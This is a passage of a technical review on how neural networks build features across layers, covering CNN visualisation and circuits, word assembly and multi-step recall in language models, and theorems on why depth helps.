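The reply also notes that Tigges and colleagues' analysis excluded one part of their model, an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model needs 12% of its neurons to stay within the allowance, up from 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons.

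These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function. A large model with many narrowly specialized neurons would need more of them per token, as inneratom-ai found. But the claim is of limited use for understanding a prediction, because 286,000 legible neurons are still far too many to read. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure but has not yet published it.

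All of this concerns the hidden units of MLPs, not the residual stream. ReLU and similar functions act on each hidden unit separately, which gives individual units a special status. Nothing comparable singles out individual numbers in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have practically the same model, so it makes little sense to ask what the stream's 300th number means. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that interference everywhere would create too much noise, and that the stream needs compression much more because it has to carry what every layer writes in a vector of fixed length.

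## How features are carried, combined and created from one layer to the next

To test the premise that later layers compute features from earlier ones, we have to identify the earlier features and the feature they produce, and show how the weights turn one into the other. Researchers have done this for a modest number of features, first in image networks and later in language models. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) call layer-by-layer building "the original narrative of deep learning" in *Thread*, the introduction to a series of such studies. In the best-understood cases, networks do build features from other features. But this can take only a few layers out of dozens, and some features then persist through many layers before the network uses them.

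### Pictures of features

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked for stages in how an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet builds features. They picked one activation in a middle layer, set all the others in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards until they reached pixels. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value, so they recorded these positions when running the network forwards and used them when running it backwards. The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph, with the parts that caused the activation standing out.

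They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map, a set of units that detect the same pattern in different places. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper ones took 40 to 50.

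This is the sequence that the usual account predicts, but the evidence is partly subjective. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, points out that the people who invented the method typically interpret such pictures by eye. People can also easily misjudge what a unit detects. One layer 5 map responded to nine image patches that seemed to have nothing in common, until the visualisations showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

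Zeiler and Fergus also ran a more objective test, in which they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the network's activity and answer changed. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face reduced the activity of the strongest layer 5 map and sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". The top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the car, but the answer depended most on the wheel. So the network uses the objects, but the most active feature isn't always the one that matters most to the answer. Neither the pictures nor the grey square test shows how a dog's face in layer 4 arises from the textures in layer 3.

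### Assembling a car

Olah and colleagues read the weights between individual neurons in InceptionV1 to see how later features are built from earlier ones. Their simplest example is a family of neurons in an early layer that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before. A 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a simpler curve detector to a later one, and the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. At each point on that curve, the later neuron becomes more active if the simpler one has detected a piece of curve running in the right direction. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points.

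The researchers then set new weights by hand according to this explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector. However, many small weights remain unexplained, and the published grids combine the weights of two consecutive steps while ignoring a ReLU between them.

Deeper in the network, a car detector looks for wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of the essay, lists the body of the car as a third ingredient. A small example with invented numbers shows how weights can do this. Suppose that the layer below reports windows, car bodies and wheels at three heights, and that the car detector has these weights:

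| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Body | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Wheel | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With a bias of −1.5 followed by ReLU, four pictures give the following results:

| Picture | Windows | Body | Wheels | Sum with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Car with its wheels hidden | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upside-down car | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
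| Jumble, with windows and wheels at both top and bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the negative weights were zero, the jumble would score 1.5, the same as a real car, because every part would be in the right place somewhere. The negative weights make the detector respond to how the parts are arranged, not just to their presence. The bias sets how many parts have to be there, so the detector can still respond to a car with a missing wheel.

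Olah and colleagues found a longer circuit for dogs' heads, which spans four layers. One group of neurons handles heads facing left and another handles heads facing right, and at each step the two groups inhibit each other. Neurons at the end then respond to either. The researchers were surprised that training had found this solution, since the network could have looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The last step combines features differently from the car detector, which needs several parts together, roughly an AND, and so makes the feature more specific. The final dog neurons accept either direction, roughly an OR, which makes the feature more general by discarding the direction in which the dog is facing.

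These circuits are good evidence that one trained network builds some of its features in the way the usual account describes. They are weaker evidence of how typical the process is, because the researchers selected the examples. The researchers also had not yet tested the dog circuit by editing the weights when they published it. The dispute over superposition is about what happens to the car feature in the next layer.

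### Recognising objects by their texture

A network could also name objects correctly without assembling them from parts. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always named the shape, but when a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet named either the shape or the texture, it chose the texture more than three quarters of the time.

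In the same year Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks that couldn't use large-scale shape even in principle. Their BagNets look at an image through small overlapping patches, compute the evidence for each class in every patch separately, and average it:

score for a class = average over patches p of s(p)

An average doesn't depend on order, so a BagNet would give the jumble and the car the same scores if both contained the same patches. Yet with 33×33-pixel patches from 224×224-pixel images, the right class was among the network's top five predictions 87.6% of the time.

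This is a serious objection to the sequence of edges, parts and objects. Zeiler and Fergus's photographs of dogs would also activate a unit that detected only dog fur. Olah and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty and complained that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object. For particular neurons, the positions of the weights help to tell the two apart. A pure texture detector would not respond to wheels only when they are low in the picture. But a network can contain a car detector and still base most of its answers on texture.

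The objection is compatible with the claim that later layers compute features from earlier ones. A BagNet is itself a deep network, and its layers still combine simple patterns into more complicated ones, but only within small patches of the image. Success on ImageNet therefore doesn't show how far up the hierarchy a network goes, which weakens LeCun and colleagues' 2015 argument from the practical success of convolutional networks.

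Networks learned to prefer texture from a particular kind of training, not because of their architecture. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by repainting the training images in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Trained on these images, the same ResNet-50 came to prefer shape. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, chose the shape 87% of the time, which is much closer to the human figure of about 96% than earlier models were. This result isn't evidence that ViT-22B assembles shapes from edges and parts, because a model's answers can favor shape without it doing so.

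### Making words out of fragments

Language models start from tokens, and a tokenizer may split a word at places unrelated to its meaning. For example, it can split "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". The model then has to combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word, a process called detokenization.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found the beginnings of this process in the weights of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, without running the model on any text. In the first layer, one part of the score for how well a query matches a key depends only on which two tokens are involved. Leaving out a rescaling factor, it is

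eᵢ W eⱼᵀ

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the starting vectors of the current and the earlier token and W combines the query and key weights. They computed this for pairs of tokens and looked at which earlier tokens scored highest. In one of the layer's attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights), the best match for "tarian" was "Liber". In another, the best matches for "Jackson" included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other parts of the score depend on position and favour nearby tokens. Together they direct attention to tokens that are both close and likely to belong to the same word or name.

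Attention of this kind can bring the pieces together, but the model still has to combine them into a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) explains how this happens in Llama2-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. Busigin and Pinter artificially split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so they could compare the split and whole versions. If the model has combined "po" and "or" properly, its vector at "or" should be close to its vector for the single token "poor". Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between these two vectors near the end of the network, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

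The higher a split's canonicity score, the more often the model predicts the same next token as it does after the intact word. Its top prediction matched 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest scores, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model still predicts words such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

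Busigin and Pinter then compared successful and failed splits that had one token in common. "Po" plus "or" succeeds (0.91), while "err" plus "or" fails (0.48). The second token is the same, so any difference at that position must come from the first token through attention. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one, let the model finish, and measured how far its vector moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second block, since they count from 0) closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component's output. For ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't need to become one word, a comparable replacement closed only 6.2%.

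The other comparison used words with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food", which are both split after "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, whereas copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second.

Three attention heads accounted for most of the effect, but their outputs pointed only faintly towards the whole word's starting vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Attention therefore doesn't deliver the finished word. The layer 1 MLP seems to act gradually. When Busigin and Pinter scaled its output up from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this as evidence against the idea that the MLP looks up each word as a separate stored entry. Layer 1 isn't responsible for the whole effect, because canonicity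 was still fairly high without its MLP. Removing the MLP of layer 0 did about as much damage.

Longer words need a few more layers. By layer 2, the vector at the last token of a two-token word contained enough information to close 80% of the gap. Six-token words reached that point by layer 6. The middle tokens help by passing information along. Each does this within two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the token to its left.

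The same division of labour between attention and MLP appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families. The number of layers differed, and it followed the way in which each model encodes the position of tokens:

| Position encoding | Layers needed to close 80% of the gap |
|---|---|
| Rotary (RoPE), which gives attention the distance between tokens | 1 to 5 |
| Learned absolute, with a learned vector for each position | 5 to 10 |

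BLOOM-7B1, whose encoding (ALiBi) also depends on distance, fell in between. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with direct access to distances can find the previous token in one step, while other heads must first identify which token that is. This explanation fits all twelve models but hasn't been tested. It would also explain why Kamoda and colleagues found only part of the process in the first layer of GPT-2, which uses learned absolute positions.

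Word assembly is one of the clearest cases of a language model making a new feature at a known place. Unlike the wheels and windows in the car example, "po" and "or" contribute nothing to the meaning of "poor", so the model must have learned the combination itself. The resulting feature is "higher-level" only in the sense that it is more useful later in the network. The method needs a single-token version of every word, so the evidence doesn't cover rare names and technical terms that are always split into several tokens, for which assembly matters most.

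### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model that completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" might first work out the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the middle step, Texas, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

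They couldn't read it from the neurons directly, because they regarded most neurons as too mixed to interpret. Instead they used a replacement model, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It substitutes a much larger set of artificial units for the model's MLP neurons, with only a few active at a time. (Both papers call these units "features", so the word here means part of the machinery.) The activations of the units at layer k are

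aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

where xₖ is the residual stream, Eₖ is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. Each unit can write to the MLP outputs at its own layer and at every later one, so the replacement for the MLP output at layer l is

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

where Dₖ,ₗ is a learned matrix from the units of layer k to the output at layer l. Training makes ŷₗ as close as possible to what the real MLP produces and penalises activity, which keeps most units silent. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units.

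For a given prompt, the researchers calculate each active unit's direct contribution to each later unit by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. The resulting graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. They remove the weak connections and group units with related meanings by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed units for Dallas activating units for Texas, while units for "capital" activated units that promote naming a capital. Both paths led to units that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer that didn't depend on the two steps.

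These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but hardly affected the units for saying a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "capital" units weakened the units for saying a capital but had little effect on the Texas units. When the researchers suppressed the units for saying a capital directly, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

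The most convincing test replaced the middle step, Texas. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which units represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Later layers must have taken the state from the representation and computed its capital. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state also worked in some cases, but required a stronger intervention.

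The method has considerable limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement model gave the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, although these left out the easiest cases. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the two models' outputs match exactly. But matching outputs don't guarantee that the models reach them in the same way, and the correction terms themselves have no interpretation. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show that information about Texas moved to the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there.

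The evidence for the middle step no longer depends on this one method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used 100 similar questions, half about US states and half about countries, and an automated procedure found a group of units for the middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made that answer more likely. *ADAG* (2026) traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After an intervention on a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with 93% probability, so it reached the state but not its capital. After an intervention on a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" was still 53%. The model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the group may not have contained all of the Texas information.

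### Features that stay in the stream

In most of these examples, a later layer uses a feature soon after an earlier one computes it. Many features go unused for longer, and some are never used again. What happens to them depends on the architecture.

In a plain chain of layers, a feature survives only if the next layer computes it again. A ReLU layer can copy a positive activation by giving it a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, but the copy takes up a unit in every layer. Without a copy, the information gradually disappears. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and measured how consistently a layer's activations changed from one dog to the next. On their scale, where lower means more consistent, covering the left eye scored 0.069 in layer 5, compared with 0.107 for covering random places. In layer 7 the scores were 0.068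 and 0.073, so the left eye no longer stood out. Five photographs is a very small sample, but the result is plausible, because by layer 7 the network may be distinguishing breeds, and the location of the left eye helps little with that.

With residual connections, a feature persists unless a later layer removes it. If layer 5 adds 2v to the stream and no later layer writes anything along the direction v, then 2v is still there at the end. Layer norm rescales the whole stream, so the feature's share shrinks as other layers add their outputs, but no layer has to copy the feature forward. To remove it, a later layer has to add −2v. Language models appear to remove some features too. Busigin and Pinter cite a 2024 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which found that the vector at the last token of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers, apparently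 because that information is less useful once the model has represented the whole word.

The Dallas question gives an idea of how many layers can pass between a feature forming and the model using it. *MicroLens* (2026) repeated the question in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open-weight model from Google, using a lens, which turns an intermediate vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary. At the token "Dallas", "Texas" was among the five highest-scoring words from layer 6 onwards. It didn't appear at the last token of the prompt until layer 23, and "Austin" followed at layer 26. So the model had the first step of the answer by layer 6 but made little visible use of it for about 17 layers. Swapping Texas for California at the Dallas token again produced "Sacramento".

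Researchers at first trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, so a feature that stayed in the stream for ten layers could appear in ten different lists. One way to find these duplicates was to match features between the lists afterwards, as Daniel Balcells and colleagues did for neighbouring layers in 2024. They found that a considerable number of features passed through from the previous layer, some were approximately logical combinations of earlier features, and others became more specialised.

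Another remedy was to train one dictionary for several layers at once. The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, reads from several layers and reconstructs all of them from a shared set of units, though each unit may have a different direction in each layer. The replacement model used for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related design. Because its units can write to every later layer, it can represent a feature that persists across layers once, where separate dictionaries for each layer might need a chain of copies. This makes the graphs much simpler, but a graph can have fewer steps than the number of layers involved.

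In 2025, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream from all layers, using the same directions at every layer. For any given token, a unit was often active at only one layer, though the layer varied from token to token. If features stayed in the stream unchanged, we would expect the same unit to be active over many layers. Findings like this encouraged the view that a model represents a concept differently at different depths, so that a direction found at layer 10 might mean something else at layer 20.

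In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing at different layers (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. One can therefore remove that vector from its own layer, add it at another, and see whether it has the same effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

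This is compatible with the earlier studies if the contents of the stream change more than the code in which layers write them. Layers keep adding and removing things, so a dictionary trained on the whole stream will find different units active at different depths, but a particular vector can still have much the same effect wherever it is added. With a shared code, a late layer can combine something layer 3 wrote with something layer 19 wrote, without any layer in between translating or copying it. A transformer layer can therefore build directly on what earlier layers wrote, not just on the output of the layer before it. The finding is approximate and concerns only what neurons write. Attention can still move a feature to another position and change its direction on the way, as in the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas describe.

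## Why more layers should help: the theoretical arguments

The circuits for cars and for the capital of Texas show that some networks build features in stages, but not why a network should need many layers. In principle one hidden layer is enough, because with enough units it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. The theoretical case for depth is that "enough" can be an absurdly large number. The argument has four premises:

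- Some functions are compositions, meaning that they apply simple steps to the results of other simple steps.
- Deep networks can express compositions with few units, while shallow ones may need a huge number.
- The tasks we care about are compositions.
- Gradient descent, the standard training method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, finds the composed solution.

Theorists have proved that deep networks can represent some compositions of functions with fewer units than shallow networks need. It is much harder to show that real tasks involve such compositions and that training finds the right solution.

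### Folding an interval

The clearest proof that depth saves units needs only one input. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used the tent map, which takes two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

The graph of T(x) is a tent that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) forms a complete tent in half the width. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) covers the same range backwards, so T(T(x)) forms a second tent. Each further application of T doubles the number of tents for the same reason, so k applications give 2ᵏ straight pieces.

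A network with one hidden layer of m units outputs a constant plus a weighted sum of m terms of the form ReLU(wx + b). Each term is straight except for one bend at x = −b/w. The sum can bend only where one of its terms does, so it has at most m bends and m + 1 straight pieces.

| Applications of T | Units when stacked, two per layer | Straight pieces | Least number of units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
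| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

Ten layers with 20 units in total can therefore compute a function that a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to compute. Extra layers multiply the number of pieces, rather than just adding to it as extra units in a layer do, because the first layer folds the interval in half. It maps both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6, so later layers process them identically. (The hidden layer of the XOR network folds (0,1) onto (1,0) in the same way.) A shallow network needs separate units for each copy of a shape that the deep network computes only once.

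A smaller shallow network can't closely approximate the ten-layer function. With 100 hidden units, its output can cross the height ½ at most 101 times, while the ten-layer function crosses it 1,024 times. Between crossings, the shallow network's output stays on one side of ½ while the ten-layer function keeps moving above and below it. Telgarsky's inequality then implies that the shallow network is on the wrong side throughout at least 40% of the 1,025 intervals between the ten-layer function's crossings, compared with 50% for guessing.

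Telgarsky also proved a version in which the shallower network has several layers. For every k, a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 ReLU units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate well. For k = 20, the deeper network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million units. Because the two depths differ so much, the theorem doesn't establish how much a single extra layer helps. At about the same time, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir had shown that going from one hidden layer to two can save exponentially many units. Nobody could prove the same for adding one layer to a deeper network until ten years later, when Safran's *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proved it for every fixed depth. For inputs of d numbers, the deeper network needs a width that grows no faster than d⁴, while a network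 with one layer fewer needs a width that grows roughly as 2ᵈ.

Both theorems rely on extreme functions. The slope of the tent function doubles with every layer, so after ten layers a change of 0.001 in the input can take the output from 0 to 1. Safran's theorem requires either inputs exponentially far from zero or, equivalently, an exponentially steep function. Removing this condition for deeper networks while keeping the others would settle old open problems about the power of logical circuits, so it is unlikely to happen soon. The label of a photograph does not normally change a thousand times as one pixel gets brighter, and neither theorem shows that depth reduces the size of the network needed for photographs.

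### Are real tasks compositions?

*Position* (2025), an essay on the theory of deep learning, gives a very general argument. Any function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of steps that each use only a few inputs, so a deep network of moderate size can represent it. The argument applies to recognising dogs if brains do that efficiently. It also applies to encryption, but nobody expects a network to learn a good cipher from examples of its output. The essay accepts that being able to represent a function does not guarantee being able to learn it.

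Another clue is how little data networks need. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) note in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that ImageNet has an effective dimension of about 50 (its images vary in roughly 50 independent ways). Learning an arbitrary function of 50 variables would take more than 10²⁰ examples, but ImageNet has about 10⁷. The task must have some structure that networks exploit, though this alone doesn't show that the structure is hierarchical.

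*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) argues that the labels people produce reveal some of the intermediate steps by which they recognise things. For example, people label wheels, windows and curves as well as cars. The internet has a vast number of such labels, from the very simple to the very complex. This is a plausible explanation of why human data might suit deep networks, but Daniely's mathematical version of it models the brain as a simple circuit.

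### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues generated synthetic data whose hierarchy they knew exactly. Their Random Hierarchy Model starts with a class and replaces it with a group of s high-level features, chosen at random from m permitted groups. "Dog" might become "face, body" or "tail, paws". The model then replaces each of those features with one of its own m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels in total. The network sees only the bottom row, which has sᴸ symbols, and has to name the class. The permitted groups are picked at random but stay fixed for a given task. No group can come from two different features, so the class is always recoverable. Groups that come from the same feature are called synonyms.

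Take 8 classes, with s = 2, L = 3, and 8 groups for each class and feature. An input then has 8 symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. In the experiments, networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels needed about

P* = (number of classes) × mᴸ

training examples, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. With one more level, the inputs have 16 symbols and there are about 280 trillion of them, but the formula gives only 32,768. For networks with a single hidden layer, the number of examples grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

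The formula comes from a clue that the data contain by chance. Because the rules are random, a given pair of symbols at the start of the input is slightly more common in some classes than in others, and synonyms have exactly the same class frequencies. A network can therefore find synonyms by, in effect, counting. Write v for the number of features at each level and n for the number of classes. For each class, mᴸ sequences of choices lead to the mv possible groups in a given place, or mᴸ/(mv) per group on average, so the frequencies differ by a fraction of about

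1/√(mᴸ/(mv))

In a training set of size P, about P/(nmv) examples combine a given class with a given group, so chance errors in the counts are a fraction of about

1/√(P/(nmv))

The two are equal when P = nmᴸ. With fewer examples, noise hides the differences.

To see how the networks solved the task, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much a layer's activations changed, divided by how much they differed between two unrelated inputs. A score of 0 means the swap doesn't change the layer's activations. In trained networks, layers from the second onwards were insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, layers from the third onwards were also insensitive to swaps one level up, and so on. This insensitivity appeared at the same training-set size at which the networks began to answer correctly.

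This is the purest example of the staged account, because each layer recovers one more level of a hierarchy that the experimenters built into the data. It also shows one sense in which later representations are "richer". They represent higher-level features, and they do so by discarding information about which synonym was in the input.

Real images are messier, but as a rough check, Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, they estimated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. However, they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, so the agreement is weak evidence.

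Two control experiments show that enough layers and a hierarchical task are not sufficient for learning. In the first, the researchers trained networks in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights change so little that the network learns no new features. A network of the right depth still needed an exponential number of examples. In the second, they chose rules that kept the hierarchy but made every group equally common in every class, so that a group's frequency gave no clue to the class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs.

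### Functions that need depth too much

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, had already argued that this problem is general. Their main example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The network has to distinguish points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this with few units by folding the pieces onto one another, while a shallow one needs exponentially many to get every point right.

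How hard it is to learn depends on which gaps the examples come from. If they come from gaps of all sizes, a shallow network can get most answers right by learning the large gaps. If they come only from the smallest gaps, it can do little better than guess. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in the second case gradient descent is very likely to fail at any depth, provided n is large enough for the size of the network. After 20 rounds, the remaining pieces cover only 0.03% of the interval, so the bends in an untrained network's output almost certainly miss them all. The output is then a straight line within each piece, which can't separate the finely interleaved examples. Small changes to the weights make almost no difference to the loss, so gradient descent gets little information about how to change them.

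They conjectured that, in general, if shallow networks can do no better than guess at a task, gradient descent can't train a deep network to do it either. If they are right, no network would learn the functions that best demonstrate the power of depth, which probably include the tent map with many layers. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves part of the conjecture under technical assumptions, relating what a deep network can learn by gradient descent to what three-layer networks can approximate.

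Depth can still be useful despite this objection. In experiments on a two-dimensional Cantor set with gaps of all sizes, deeper networks were more accurate than shallower ones, and a wide enough five-layer network made almost no errors. Similarly, in the Random Hierarchy Model, a shallow network that sees only one group of symbols can do slightly better than chance, which gives training somewhere to start. When a single group gave no such clue, the deep networks failed, as the conjecture would predict. Depth seems to help most on tasks where a shallow network can make some progress but can't fully solve the problem. However, *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) proves that many hierarchical functions of independent inputs are hard to learn because small random changes to the input scramble the answer.

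### Proofs that training can find the layers

Until recently, most proofs about training covered networks of two or three layers. Three results from 2026 go further, although each needs favourable conditions.

The first concerns the Random Hierarchy Model itself. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learit from roughly mᴸ examples. They train one layer at a time, starting at the bottom, and each layer is trained to predict the class from a single group of symbols. One group isn't enough to predict the class reliably, so the layer learns the probability of each class given that group. Synonyms have the same probabilities and so get nearly the same output, which lets the next layer treat them as one symbol. The network therefore learns the intermediate features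 without labels for them. But the proof assumes that the designer knows how many symbols form a group, and it doesn't show that shallow networks need more data.

A proof covering both sides followed in July, for a different task. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), Ren, Wang and Lee study inputs x₁, x₂, … that are each 1 or −1. The target is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, such as x₁x₂, products of four, such as x₁x₂x₃x₄, and so on up to the product of all of them. With 16 inputs there are 65,536 possible products, and the number doubles with each extra input. A deep network can avoid searching them all because its first layer finds the useful pairs, and each later layer tries only combinations of the products that earlier layers kept. Networks with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can't even approximate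 the target. This half of the proof assumes bounded weights and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

Daniely's theorem applies to residual networks and covers much deeper hierarchies. It requires every training example to come with all its labels at every level, so a picture of a car would also carry labels for its wheels and curves. Ordinary training sets usually give one label per picture, a case Daniely leaves open. In the proof, one level of the hierarchy can take many layers. Once the network predicts a label correctly, further layers only make the prediction more decisive, until the next level can use it.

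All three proofs train one layer at a time, whereas in practice all the layers train together. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this matters, because training the higher layers can repair the lower ones. They give the example of a network that has to learn

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would use this to compute the squared term. But training the lower layers alone also makes them fit the squared term, which is too complicated for them. They may end up with something like (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly includes x₃. If the higher layers train at the same time, they gradually account for the squared term, so approximating it in the lower layers no longer reduces the error, and x₃ drops out of the feature.

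Allen-Zhu and Li saw something similar in AlexNet. They trained only its first layer for 80 passes through the data, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved again. So what the lower layers learn depends on the layers above them, even though information flows upwards when the network computes an answer. Their proof of this effect uses units that square their input and assumes that each extra layer contributes much less than the one before. It also requires depth to grow more slowly than log log d, which is still below 5 when d is a million.

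### Networks that could use depth but don't

A proof that training can find a hierarchical solution does not show that a particular network has found one. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares transformers with one and two blocks on the same artificial grammars. When the networks learned a grammar in stages, both did equally well at first, but then the one-block network stalled while the two-block network reached the best possible loss. The second block made no difference on sparse grammars, which the networks learned in a single step.

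Sometimes a trained network doesn't learn the hierarchy in its task. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), the right answer depended on working through a tree of prerequisites, and a procedure that did so was always correct. The trained transformers did no better than a small network given only the sum of the inputs, and shuffling the inputs, which destroys the tree, left their accuracy unchanged. Ordinary training led them to a shortcut that ignores the tree, but this doesn't show that a transformer is unable to compute it.

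## What can be read from each layer, and whether the network uses it

In the Random Hierarchy Model, "richer" has a clear meaning because the experimenters built the hierarchy and could check which levels each layer had recovered. The levels in a photograph or a newspaper article are unknown, so researchers usually test premise 2 by training a small classifier on a layer's activations and measuring what it can predict from them. Some properties become easier to predict in deeper layers, while others become harder. A property can also be perfectly predictable from a layer's activations without affecting what the network does.

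### Why a layer can't add information

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits that B reveals about A. The data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In a plain chain of layers, the second layer depends on the right answer only through the first, and the first only through the input, so

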